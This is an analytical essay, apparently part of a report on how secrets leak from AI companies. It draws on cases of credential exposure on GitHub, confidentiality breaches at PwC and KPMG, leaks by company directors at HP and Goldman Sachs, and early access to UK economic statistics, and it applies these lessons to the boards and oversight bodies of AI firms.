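A 2025 scan by the security firm Wiz seems to show that a company's size has little effect on whether it leaks credentials. Wiz searched GitHub for passwords, access keys and similar credentials belonging to the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms. It found that 65% of those with a presence on the site had exposed some, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. One company with about a dozen GitHub members and no public code had leaked credentials, while another with 28 members and 60 public code repositories had not. Wiz credited the second company with managing its credentials well.

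That pair of companies is weak evidence against a link between size and risk. Suppose risk is exactly proportional to the number of members, and a company with 28 members has the average 65% chance of a leak. A company with 12 members would then have a 36% chance. About one time in eight, the smaller company would leak and the larger one would not, and Wiz could pick a striking pair from dozens of companies. A better test would compare the share of companies that leaked at each size and adjust for how much code each had published.

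Some of the exposed credentials that Wiz found could have given access to private models or training data, but the scan doesn't show whether anyone used them. Wiz also searched the personal accounts of members and contributors, so a company could appear on the list because of something an engineer had posted on a personal account. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, and many of the companies had no official channel for receiving them.

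## Auditors, consultants and contractors

An accounting or consulting firm may profit from misusing a client's secret, because it already has other clients who would pay for advice based on what it knows. It may therefore have less reason to investigate than an employer whose engineer takes files to a rival, since that employer is the victim.

Suppose the AI company with the cheaper training method hired an auditor whose consulting arm also advised a rival on computing costs. Even without a copy of the method, the consultants could steer the rival toward it if they knew that it works and roughly how. The same conflict of interest arises when a firm advises both a government on new rules and the companies that will have to follow them.

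### PwC and the Treasury's tax plans

In December 2013 four partners at PwC Australia agreed in writing to keep secret what they learned in a Treasury advisory group on tax avoidance by multinational companies. One of them, Peter Collins, was leading the firm's international tax practice by 2015, when the government was preparing a law to make large technology companies pay more tax in Australia.

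According to PwC Australia's *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023), Collins emailed two internal mailing lists on 5 August 2015 to confirm that the law would start on 1 January 2016, which Treasury had told the group in confidence. The same day another partner, Paul McNab, told at least one multinational that January remained likely, and a second client also got confirmation of the date. McNab had already used Collins's position and secrecy agreement to attract business. In May he told clients and potential clients that Collins was helping Treasury design its options, but that "confidentiality agreements prevent him discussing his work in detail".

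According to *PwC* (2023), an Australian Senate committee's report on the scandal, 63 current or former partners and staff received at least one email with confidential information about the law. Counting only the four signatories would have underestimated the number of people who had the information by a factor of about 16. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 0.4% with four people and 6.1% with 63. PwC says the vast majority of recipients had no reason to know the information was confidential. If so, they may not be to blame, but they also had no reason to guard it.

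The firm's account also lists other disclosures:

| Subject of the consultation | Who shared the material | Who received it | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international tax reports, 2014–2015 | Collins and two other signatories | PwC tax partners | Mostly comments for the reply to Treasury |
| Companies exploiting differences between national tax rules, 2015 | Collins | One partner | Not given |
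| Sales tax on digital currencies, 2016 | A former partner | PwC colleagues | Not given |
| The black economy, 2017 | A former partner | One partner | Comments |
| An international agreement on tax treaties, 2017 | Collins | PwC colleagues and a client | Not given |
| Australia's tax treaties | A former partner | PwC colleagues | Not given |

Three of the four people who signed in December 2013 passed material to colleagues who had not signed. That rate is far higher than any leak rate for Americans with security clearances. Most of these partners probably didn't think of it as leaking, since asking a colleague for comments is ordinary work in a professional firm. But the information still reached people its owner had not authorised, which brought it one step closer to clients.

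### Seven years to come out

In 2016 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) noticed companies working to avoid the new law and demanded documents from the big accounting firms. By the end of 2017 this investigation had turned up hints that Collins had broken his undertaking. Secrecy rules stopped the ATO from telling Treasury the details, so it could express only general concerns. In February 2018 Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with Treasury, whose secrets he had already shared. An AI company could face the same problem if its overseers are each bound to secrecy and cannot warn it about one another.

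The ATO gave documents to the police in March 2018, but about a year later the two agencies concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. In July 2020 the ATO referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax agents. The board's findings reached the press in January 2023, nearly seven and a half years after the August 2015 email. In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's internal emails, heavily redacted.

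PwC missed several chances to find out sooner. In 2017 its risk team found an email in which Collins described a meeting as "all supposed to be secret". Collins replied, apparently correctly, that he had signed nothing for that consultation, and nobody searched further. PwC kept no register of the undertakings its people had signed. When the ATO raised the matter in 2019, the risk team wrongly believed that the 2017 review had dealt with it.

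In January 2016 Tom Seymour, then head of the tax practice, congratulated McNab on work that McNab credited partly to Collins's "intelligence". Seymour became chief executive in 2020 and oversaw the firm's response to the board's investigation.

The harm from the leak is disputed. The Senate committee wrote that the leak had put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. PwC says it has found no evidence that the tax structures it proposed relied on confidential information, and it quotes a senior ATO official who said that Australia lost no revenue. The committee also accused PwC of a deliberate cover-up, partly because the firm had wrongly claimed legal privilege over many documents. PwC denies using privilege to withhold any document showing a breach.

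The board cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff and report to it twice a year. Seymour resigned as chief executive in May 2023 and lost his registration for four years in September 2025, according to the Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Three other partners received cautions, which the board does not publish, and two of them still worked at the firm. A police investigation was still open.

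A second committee report, the Australian Senate's *PwC* of March 2024, describes how emails had also gone to partners in Britain, Asia and the Americas. The law firm Linklaters cleared overseas partners of using the information commercially, but PwC disciplined six executives for not asking enough questions. Brown reported in *PwC executives accused of 'thumbing nose at parliament'* that PwC's global office would not release the Linklaters report, even to the head of PwC Australia.

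The commercial penalty was much larger than the official ones. PwC had 188 federal contracts worth about A$507 million in January 2023, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). It sold its government consulting business in November 2023 and agreed in 2024 to stop bidding for federal work. By June 2025 it had three contracts left, worth A$11.6 million.

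### KPMG and the inspection lists

In the United States, the leak came from the auditors' overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and keeps the list secret until it notifies the firm. Of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, 23 had deficiencies. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how KPMG tried to improve that record.

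KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files, including the 2015 inspection list. On his first day at KPMG, in May 2015, he had lunch with David Middendorf and other senior partners. Sweet later testified that Middendorf told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet handed over the list within days. He also pushed KPMG to hire a friend at the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder, who sent him confidential information before she joined the firm that August.

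Holder's source at the PCAOB was Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 he read her the names of 13 KPMG clients over the phone. She passed them to Sweet, who told Middendorf and two other partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt. KPMG had already signed off the audits, but its rules allowed 45 days to complete the files. Staff reviewed and revised the paperwork for seven banks on the list. Britt told the audit teams that the work was part of a routine programme.

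That year's inspections found no problems with how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, a longstanding weakness. After the scheme came out, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in that area at six of them. The leak had made the original inspections useless as a measure of KPMG's work. Whittle had worried that the problems would reappear without another list. An AI company that learned in advance which dangerous abilities a regulator planned to test for could similarly distort the results.

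Wada supplied 47 names in February 2017, and Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". Six people formed the core of the scheme, although a KPMG director and an outside consultant also received details of how the PCAOB chose audits. Few people knew the source, but the conspirators could not use the information without telling others. The scheme failed when Sweet warned an audit partner about a coming inspection and she became suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB 21 months after Sweet's first day.

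Wada was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the 2017 list, according to a separate SEC order. All three PCAOB officials who leaked had therefore either joined the firm they inspected or wanted to. An evaluator's staff might be tempted to leak by the prospect of a job at the AI company they test or at one of its rivals.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. Courts convicted all six conspirators of federal fraud charges, and Wada received a nine-month prison sentence, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. In August 2023, however, prosecutors asked to drop the charges against Middendorf and Wada. They had concluded from recent court rulings that the inspection plans were not property under the wire-fraud law, because the plans had only regulatory value. Courts vacated the other four convictions on similar grounds, the last being Holder's in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's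 *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The SEC still barred all six from practising before it, and most lost or surrendered their accounting licences.

Trade secret law protects an AI training method because the method has a commercial owner. A regulator's plan for testing a model may have no value outside regulation, so leaking it might not be fraud. A government that wants to punish such leaks may need to pass a law for that purpose.

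### One client's papers, another client's audit

PwC and the American KPMG firm obtained secrets from government bodies, whereas the secrets at KPMG Australia belonged to other clients. On 24 March 2026 Senator Deborah O'Neill told parliament about a whistleblower's allegations that the firm had used confidential board papers from the property company Lendlease to support bids to audit the bank Westpac and another property company, Dexus. In June the firm confirmed that staff had also shared sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus with a team bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026).

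The number of people who saw the papers is not public. In May, KPMG said its staff had shared pages from two documents, one of them a client's, on a screen, according to the Department of Finance's *KPMG Whistleblower allegations* (2026). Reading a colleague's screen creates no new copy and may leave no record, so a search for forwarded files would miss it.

About two years before O'Neill's speech, a former employee had complained, but an internal investigation did not substantiate the complaint. Parliament's inquiry later questioned why the firm had interviewed so few people. It also heard that somebody had said "there is no such thing as a Chinese wall", meaning a barrier between teams that serve competing clients (Tse, 2026, *Resigning KPMG GC appeals to ‘benefit of hindsight’ during interview scrutiny*).

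Soon after the allegations became public, KPMG admitted mishandling the investigation, its chief executive and audit chief resigned, and Lendlease dropped it as auditor, according to Stockopedia's *Scandal-hit KPMG Australia will not bid for new federal work until end-September*. The firm expelled its former chief operating officer, Eileen Hoggett, who called the expulsion unprecedented. Santhebennur (2026) reported in *‘Naughtiest kid in the class’* that the inquiry asked why the penalties for the partners involved differed so much. By October the firm was considering a $100 million credit line from KPMG's global organisation as clients left, according to International Business Times' *KPMG Australia Considers $100M Emergency Global Loan Amid Client Losses* (2026).

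### Taking a job in order to leak

Charles Littlejohn leaked Donald Trump's tax returns, and neither he nor his employer made money from the leak. He had worked on and off from 2008 to 2013 for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which also employed Edward Snowden. In 2017 he applied to rejoin the firm to get access to Trump's tax returns, according to FEDagent's *Ex-IRS Contractor Littlejohn Sentenced for Disclosing Trump Tax Returns*. The firm placed him at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). He used broad searches that would not attract attention, and uploaded files to a private website because the IRS had systems to flag large downloads. By the end of 2018 he had 15 years of Trump's tax data.

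Between 2018 and 2020, he gave *The New York Times* and ProPublica information about Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. Prosecutors said the leaks appeared to be "unparalleled in the IRS's history", according to Associated Press' *Ex-IRS contractor gets five years in prison*. They charged him in September 2023, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of five years in prison. Booz Allen condemned his actions. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, later cut its contracts with the firm, according to WLRN's *Fatima Hussein*.

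Littlejohn told the court that he had expected to end up there, and the threat of prison did not stop him. The formulas for leak risk also work badly for people like him. They treat recipients as a more or less random group, each with some chance of leaking, but Littlejohn sought out the secret. Suppose that one person in a million would take a job to expose a particular file. If an evaluator filled ten posts at random from the whole population, it could expect to hire 0.00001 such people. If it filled them at random from 100 applicants, three of whom were such people, it could expect to hire 0.3, which is 30,000 times as many. These numbers are invented. The effect is most likely where strangers already care about the contents, as they might with a suppressed safety finding. Few people would change jobs to reveal a cheaper way of training a model unless someone paid them.

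### Whether known breaches are rare

Defenders of professional firms can point out that the firms handle enormous amounts of confidential data and that few breaches come to light. The four largest accounting networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have eight firms in the United States and Australia. Three scandals at those firms from 2013 to 2026 amount to one every 37 firm-years, or about 0.027 per firm per year. That is close to the rate of 0.02 assumed earlier for each organisation's computer systems, although here people misused the information on purpose. The rate is for a whole firm, so if each firm had 1,000 clients, a given client could expect its secrets to be involved in such a scandal about once in 37,000 years.

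The true rate is probably much higher. PwC did not search its partners' email thoroughly until the Tax Practitioners Board investigated it, and partners at other firms may forward papers for comment just as freely without anyone having checked. Breaches can also take years to surface, and if seven years is typical, most of those committed since 2019 are still hidden. In July 2026 the Australian corporate regulator began examining complaints about audit conduct at all four firms, according to InDaily's *KPMG scandal sparks wider probe into big four* (2026). That examination may show whether KPMG was unusual.

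Some information also passes between companies without any document. An auditor who works for two rivals learns how each runs its business, and may give one of them better advice because of what they learned from the other. Neither client would notice anything wrong, and the auditor might not either, so the number of scandals doesn't show how often this happens.

As with security clearances, the average rate understates the risk to a valuable secret. Many of PwC's clients wanted to know about the new tax law, and KPMG itself wanted the inspection lists. Every AI company would likewise want a better way to train its models.

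### Reputation and licences

Firms caught leaking suffer damage to their reputations. PwC's scheme brought in at least A$2.5 million in new income, according to the Senate committee. Even a 1% chance of losing A$507 million in government contracts would have meant an expected loss of about twice that, so the firm as a whole had a strong reason not to leak. But the partners who won the work got the credit at once, while the firm's losses came about eight years later. By then Seymour had risen from head of tax to chief executive. Clients may also punish a firm for admitting a breach, which gives its managers a reason not to look too hard for one.

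Licensing is a weaker check. Brownlee (2026) reports in *Senator says KPMG misconduct reflects 'systemic failure' in regulation of profession* that the chartered accountants' body for Australia and New Zealand had to defend its handling of KPMG members before the parliamentary inquiry, where a senator spoke of a "systemic failure". Close inspection does not guarantee good conduct either. A review of PwC after the tax scandal praised its audit business, which outside bodies inspect, as close to best practice, but both KPMG scandals arose in audit.

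Each firm responded partly with more training. KPMG Australia (2026) promised stronger barriers between teams and mandatory training on client confidentiality. But KPMG's American auditors had been sharing answers to their training exams, including exams on courses that the SEC had ordered them to take. Some had lowered the pass mark by editing the test's web address, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. For an AI company choosing an auditor, a record of completed training is therefore weak evidence that staff will keep a secret. KPMG also changed a rule that had made the inspection scheme possible. Its American auditors must now lock their files within two business days instead of 45 days, and an outsider can check whether they do.

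## Boards of directors

An employer can fire an accountant who leaks a client's secret, even if it takes years, but a company director has no employer who can do this. Shareholders elect the directors, and managers answer to the board, so a chief executive who suspects a director of leaking is in a weak position to investigate.

Directors are few, but they can see almost everything. Suppose an AI company has 30 valuable secrets. Each of 270 engineers knows one of them, and each of nine directors knows all 30. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one director leaks is 0.9%, and the chance that at least one engineer leaks is 24%. But if leakers give away everything they know, the expected loss from each group is the same, 0.27 secrets a year.

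Many directors sit on more than one company's board. In the early 2010s, nearly 85% of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, shared at least one director with another company in the index, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025).

### Hewlett-Packard's search for a leaker

Confidential information from Hewlett-Packard (HP), the American computer maker, had been reaching the press since at least 2005, including accounts of board discussions. According to HP's *Form 8-K* (2006), a filing for investors, the company first had outside lawyers interview the directors and ask each to reaffirm the duty of confidentiality. The interviews did not reveal the source, and the leaks continued. Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, hired a security firm, which also failed to find the source after months of looking.

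In January 2006 the news site CNET published details of a board meeting, and HP tried again to find the source. This time the investigators got records of hundreds of phone calls by "pretexting", or pretending to be someone else. In a second filing, HP said the investigators had targeted seven current or former directors, nine journalists and two employees, or members of their families. They also watched a director on a trip to Colorado and emailed a journalist while posing as a fictitious disgruntled executive. The email contained a hidden tracer meant to show whether she forwarded it to her source.

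By March they had identified George Keyworth, a director since 1986, as the leaker. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2007) describes in detail the 18 May meeting where the board discussed the findings. Keyworth explained his actions and left the room. After about 90 minutes of argument, the others voted by secret ballot to ask him to resign, and he refused. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board, resigned in protest. He believed he and Dunn had agreed to warn the leaker privately, without telling the other directors who it was.

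The investigation seems to have harmed HP more than the leak did. Dunn left the board in September, and the general counsel resigned on the morning of a congressional hearing. At that hearing, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's inquiry called pretexting an invasion of privacy and probably illegal, although HP's investigators had assured the company that it was lawful (*Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, 2006). HP paid $14.5 million to settle a suit by California (JURIST, *HP agrees to settle California pretexting suit*, 2006). The state also prosecuted Dunn and three others, but a judge dismissed all charges against Dunn in March 2007 (Parloff, *HP charges dismissed*, 2007). The SEC found that HP had also broken disclosure rules by not telling investors why Perkins had resigned.

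According to WhatTheyThink, Keyworth admitted being a source for CNET's January 2006 article, but said HP's press staff had often asked him to speak to reporters. If so, he had to judge for himself where authorised briefing ended, and other directors may have been in the same position. The SEC order connects him only with that article, so the 2005 leaks may have had another source.

HP took more than a year to identify one leaker on its small board, and it succeeded only by using methods that an AI company could not safely copy. This casts doubt on the idea that a small group discourages leaking because there are so few suspects.

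### Rajat Gupta's phone calls

Rajat Gupta, a former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, sat on the boards of Goldman Sachs and Procter & Gamble. On 23 September 2008, Goldman's board met to approve a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Gupta joined by phone and hung up at about 3:53 p.m., according to an SEC order quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. About 16 seconds later he called Raj Rajaratnam, a friend and business associate who ran the hedge fund Galleon. Rajaratnam bought $27 million of Goldman shares just before the market closed and made about $840,000 the next day. The timings come from the indictment, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Goldman Sachs director Rajat Gupta arrested* (2011).

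A month later Gupta heard on another board call that Goldman was about to report a loss of $2 a share, while Wall Street expected a profit of $2.50. He phoned Rajaratnam 23 seconds after leaving the call. Galleon sold Goldman shares the next morning and avoided more than $3.6 million in losses.

The SEC (2011) put Galleon's total gains and avoided losses from Gupta's tips about Goldman and P&G at more than $23 million. About four-fifths of that came from a tip about Goldman's results for the second quarter of 2008, which Gupta had learned from the bank's chief executive. Controls on board papers and meetings would therefore not have stopped the most profitable tip.

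A jury convicted Gupta in June 2012 of conspiracy and three counts of securities fraud. He received two years in prison and a $5 million fine, and a court later added a $13.9 million penalty and permanently barred him from serving as a director of a public company (SEC, 2013). An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2014 (the law firm Patterson Belknap). But he had stayed on Goldman's board for 20 months after the Berkshire call, until May 2010, and on P&G's until March 2011 (International Business Times, *Gupta, Rajaratnam calls on Goldman, P&G*).

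Prosecutors could match Gupta's calls with Galleon's trades minute by minute, but they would have no such trades to check if a director described a training method to a friend at a rival company.

### Directors shared by rivals

Both cases are well known because the leaks were discovered, so they don't show how often boards leak. In *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, Cabezon and Hoberg (2026) looked for the effects of leaks at 4,260 American companies from 1990 to 2019. They found that 18.3% of the companies had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. They counted two companies as direct competitors if the pair was among the 1% with the most similar product descriptions in their annual reports.

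The Clayton Act, a federal law, restricts such overlaps, but the government has seldom enforced it. The best-known dispute involved Eric Schmidt, who ran Google while sitting on Apple's board. In 2008 Apple's Steve Jobs accused Schmidt of helping Google develop phones that resembled the iPhone, as Cabezon and Hoberg (2023) recount in an earlier draft of the study.

Their measure of leakiness is the share of all possible pairs among a company's competitors that have a director in common. It averaged 1.2% in the draft, which for 50 competitors is about 15 of 1,225 possible pairs. The measure covers the whole group because a secret can pass from one board to the next, and because rivals often develop similar technologies at about the same time. A company with no shared directors can therefore lose its lead when a rival leaks a similar technology.

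The draft uses a simple model to explain why companies tolerate this. Two of four competitors have discovered one technology, and the other two have discovered another. With a market size of 900 and a cost of 10 to develop each technology, each company earns 90 when nobody shares directors. When all four share, they all develop both technologies, competition increases, and each earns 52. A company that stays out while its rivals share earns only 26, so it does better to join them, even though all four would earn more if nobody shared directors.

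To test whether leaks were responsible, Cabezon and Hoberg used a change in the law. American directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, and under the "corporate opportunities doctrine" they may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company for themselves or their affiliates. Delaware began letting companies waive this rule in advance in 2000, and eight other states later did the same. The waivers reduced directors' legal risk from passing on information. If shared directors do harm by leaking, the harm should be greater where more competitors are incorporated in states that allow waivers.

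The results fit this prediction. Companies whose competitors shared more directors had more similar products, lower profits relative to their assets and lower market valuations. They spent more on research without getting more patents. In the draft's waiver test, the number and value of patents fell. Cabezon and Hoberg also tracked 699 technologies through annual reports. A company was more likely to mention a technology if its competitors had mentioned it the year before, especially if those competitors shared many directors and could waive the rule.

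This is good evidence that technology spreads faster among connected rivals, but weaker evidence about what directors do in private. No one observed a leak, and a director can influence a second board through general advice without breaking a confidence. The waiver laws could also have changed behaviour in other ways, for example by letting directors invest openly in rival businesses. The draft found similar effects when it looked instead at companies linked by directors who had worked at the same charity, club, university or company. A ban on shared directors might therefore leave much of the spread unaffected.

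By contrast, companies with related but less similar products did better when their boards were connected, perhaps because their technologies complemented each other. For an AI company, this suggests that a director who also serves a chip designer or a hospital group is a smaller worry than one who serves another AI developer.

### What a board can do about a leaker

The duty of loyalty gives a board legal grounds to object when a director leaks, but few quick remedies. Directors generally cannot dismiss a fellow director, because shareholders elect the board. HP's board could only vote to ask Keyworth to resign. On 31 August it decided not to nominate him for another term, and he resigned in September, almost four months after the vote. A director who wanted to do more damage could have leaked more in that time.

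A director who represents an investor is a harder case. The corporate opportunity doctrine bars such a director from handing the company's opportunities to the investor, unless the company has waived that protection. Companies often want these waivers to help them raise money from venture capital and private equity funds. If a company has agreed to one, a director who passes an opportunity to the investor may not have broken the law. The company would do better to agree in writing, before the director joins, which information may go to the investor.

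A board that suspects a director of leaking can discuss sensitive subjects in a committee that excludes that director. This is faster than waiting for an election and doesn't require proof of a leak. But it protects only what the director has not yet heard, and it helps only if the board suspects the right person. Gupta was on the P&G audit committee that discussed the results he allegedly passed on.

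HP tried interviews and reaffirmed promises, which failed, and a covert investigation, which found a leaker but did too much harm. The private warning Perkins favored was never tried, though it might have worked, since Keyworth admitted the leak when confronted. If it had failed, the other directors would have kept speaking freely in front of Keyworth. Prosecution punished Gupta severely, but more than four years after the first tip, and only because securities law covers trading on inside information.

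### The boards and trusts of AI companies

Members of two Anthropic bodies, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, may receive the company's secrets. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the company went public. Holders of common shares had elected two co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, elected directors to the other four seats, three of which were filled.

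The trust had four members by late October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs also belongs to a group that advises the US government on defence (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The six directors and four trustees make ten possible recipients of sensitive information, eight of them from outside the company's management. Trustees advise on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks, so they would probably learn about safety findings.

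Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A trustee caught leaking could be replaced within a year, but frequent turnover would also increase the number of people who remember what they learned. People also leave for other reasons. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Jay Kreps gave up a board seat in May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. IBM, which sells its own AI products, has bought Kreps's company, Confluent.

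Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That power might make a leaking trustee easier to deal with than Keyworth was, but it could also help the founders remove an overseer who asks awkward questions.

OpenAI's history shows how a director's loyalties can become divided. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who had advised the company since 2016, sat on its board from 2020 to 2023, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. After Musk, a co-founder, left the board in February 2018, Zilis sometimes told him what was happening at the company, according to Local News Matters (2026). In a text that year, she asked whether he wanted her to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", KEYT reported. She sent it two years before she became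 a director, so it does not show that she leaked board information. But by 2023 Musk was building a rival company, xAI, while Zilis, who had close personal ties to him, was on OpenAI's board.

A director who has no conflict when they join a board can also develop one later as the companies change. In 2025, Mike Krieger of Anthropic joined the board of Figma, a design-software company that used Anthropic's models. According to TechStory, he left in April 2026 as Anthropic moved towards selling products that would compete with Figma's. An AI company therefore needs to check its directors' other roles every year, and whenever it or one of their other companies enters a new market.

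### How much technical detail a director needs

To decide whether to approve a new model, directors need to know what it could do in the wrong hands, what testers found, how good the security is and how much the project costs. If the company has found a cheaper training method, they need to know how much it saves, because that affects the budget and the risk that others will soon build similar models. They do not normally need to know how the method works.

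A company can therefore withhold training methods from its board more easily than strategy or safety findings. Keyworth and Gupta leaked board discussions and financial results, which every board needs. According to loops, Anthropic's trust must get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. To judge such a transfer, the trustees need to know who would get the model and what it can do, but not how Anthropic trained it.

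Some decisions depend on technical detail, for example when a training method might explain dangerous behaviour in tests. Two directors with the right background could examine the method on behalf of all nine. At a yearly leak rate of 0.001 per person, this would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk instead of 0.9. Expected harm would fall by a smaller proportion than leak risk, because those two directors would understand the method best and so could explain it best to a rival.

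The board should choose these two directors itself. If managers decided what the directors could see, they could hide a safety problem by calling it a trade secret, and the board exists partly to prevent that.

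## Regulators and officials with early access to market-moving data

Prosecutors could trace Rajat Gupta's tips because a hedge fund traded on them within minutes. Leaks of official economic statistics can also show up in trading. Statistics offices publish figures such as inflation and retail sales at a fixed time each month, and currency and bond prices react within seconds. If somebody has passed a figure to a trader beforehand, prices tend to start moving early in the direction the figure will push them, which economists call pre-announcement drift. British officials also recorded who saw each figure early, so researchers can compare leaks with the number of recipients. That number fell almost to zero overnight in July 2017.

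### Early access in Britain

The UK's Office for National Statistics used to give its figures to ministers, advisers and officials 24 hours before publication, partly so that ministers could prepare their comments. In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) used freedom-of-information requests to count the people who saw the figures for gross domestic product early. They found 10 or 11 a year from 2006 to 2009, 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and about 50 from 2015. In early 2017, 41 people at five public bodies saw retail sales figures early, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Recorder. The list for employment figures had 103 names in 2014.

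That last number comes from Full Fact's *421 officials wrongly given early access to trade figures* (2014), which also explains that the law forbade these readers to disclose the figures or even hint at them. In May 2014, however, somebody sent the trade figures to 421 officials who were not on the lists and had no right to see them, about eight times as many as the 53 who were entitled to.

Kurov and his colleagues looked for leaks in the pound-dollar futures market, where traders agree today on a price for a later exchange. They took ten British releases from January 2012 to December 2019 and calculated the surprise in each, which is the gap between the published figure and economists' median forecast. Then they estimated how far the pound moved in the direction of the surprise, from 90 minutes before publication to five minutes after it. Six releases moved the pound. The ONS published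 four of these, and the other two were business surveys by IHS Markit, a private company that gave officials no early copy.

The table covers the period before July 2017. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, and the moves are for a surprise of typical size (one standard deviation).

| Release | Officials with early access | Total move, basis points | Move before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
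| Retail sales | 41 in 2017 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Inflation | Yes, number not given | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| Industrial production | Yes, number not given | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| GDP | About 50 | 6.2 | None detectable |
| Manufacturing survey | None | 11.1 | None detectable |
| Construction survey | None | 4.0 | None detectable |

For retail sales, inflation and industrial production figures, an average of 42% of the price move came before publication, and each result was significant at the 1% level. The early movement became clear about half an hour before the figures came out. The share of figures that leaked may differ from 42%, because a few traders with a little information can move a price a long way, and the figures may have leaked in only some months.

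The GDP figures suggest that leak risk does not depend only on headcount. The list of people with early access to them was at least as long as the one for retail sales, and five times as long as it had been a few years earlier, yet the pound did not drift before their release. One possible reason is that GDP surprises moved the pound about a quarter as far as retail sales surprises, so an early look at them was worth less to a trader. Spying by Americans with security clearances also seemed to depend on whether there was a buyer.

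The drift could come from very few people. If one of the 41 retail sales readers caused all of it, the rate would be one leaker in about 225 person-years, more than four times the rate of spying at Los Alamos. The real rate could be lower, because the leaker may have been an unlisted person who was forwarded the figures.

### After access ended

In *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017), John Pullinger, the head of Britain's statistical service, explained that he had cut both the number of early readers and their hours of access from 1 March 2017. By June he had concluded that this was not enough, and he stopped early access altogether from 1 July. He said the reason was damage to public trust and did not mention any particular leak. The Bank of England stopped early access to its own statistics three weeks later.

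For the four ONS releases taken together, the drift fell by 94% (significant at the 1% level), and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pound's reaction at the moment of publication grew by 32%, which is consistent with news that used to leak early now arriving on time. The market also took a few seconds longer to absorb the news.

This is good evidence that early readers were the source, but it doesn't show how leaks grow with the number of readers. The comparison is between several dozen readers and almost none, so it fits both the simple proportional formula and Quist's square law. The shorter lists of March to June 2017 might have helped distinguish the two, but four months is too little data, and Kurov and his colleagues count those months as part of the old regime.

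About a dozen journalists saw the retail sales figures some 40 minutes early, in a locked room with no internet or phones and with ONS staff watching. The drift disappeared even though the ONS continued such briefings until March 2020, so either these precautions prevented leaks or the journalists had never been the source.

Some officials still see figures early. The Bank of England asks for data it needs when setting interest rates, and the ONS publishes each request it grants. In March 2026 the ONS agreed to send the labour market figures 60 minutes before a meeting on the 16th, three days before their publication on the 19th (*Labour market statistics time series*, 2026). That is earlier than ministers used to get figures, but the recipients need them to make a decision. Elsewhere in government the old practice continues. According to one department's *Pre-release access list* (2026),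 the Prime Minister, several advisers and two data scientists, among others, get a 24-hour preview.

### Objections to the British result

Skilled forecasting, rather than leaks, might explain the drift. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes Kurov and Chen Gu's finding that careful use of public information could predict surprises in American natural gas inventories, and that prices drifted accordingly. For Britain, Kurov replies that forecasters had no reason to lose their skill on 1 July 2017. The same goes for firms that collect private data, such as satellite images. This reply seems strong to me, since the drift also never appeared before the two private surveys.

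There were also only about 30 releases of each figure to study after the change. Kurov and his colleagues dealt with this by pooling the four figures and by repeating the test with three earlier end dates, which gave similar results. The pooled estimate is still rough, with a margin of error that would allow nearly a third of the old drift to have survived.

Other things changed around that time, most importantly Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union. The researchers checked whether the vote had altered the drift in the year before access ended, and found no significant effect. They also looked at releases that the new rule did not cover. After July 2017 the pound reacted 47% less to the two private surveys and about 60% less to American releases, but more to the ONS figures, a difference that a general change in the currency market would not have caused.

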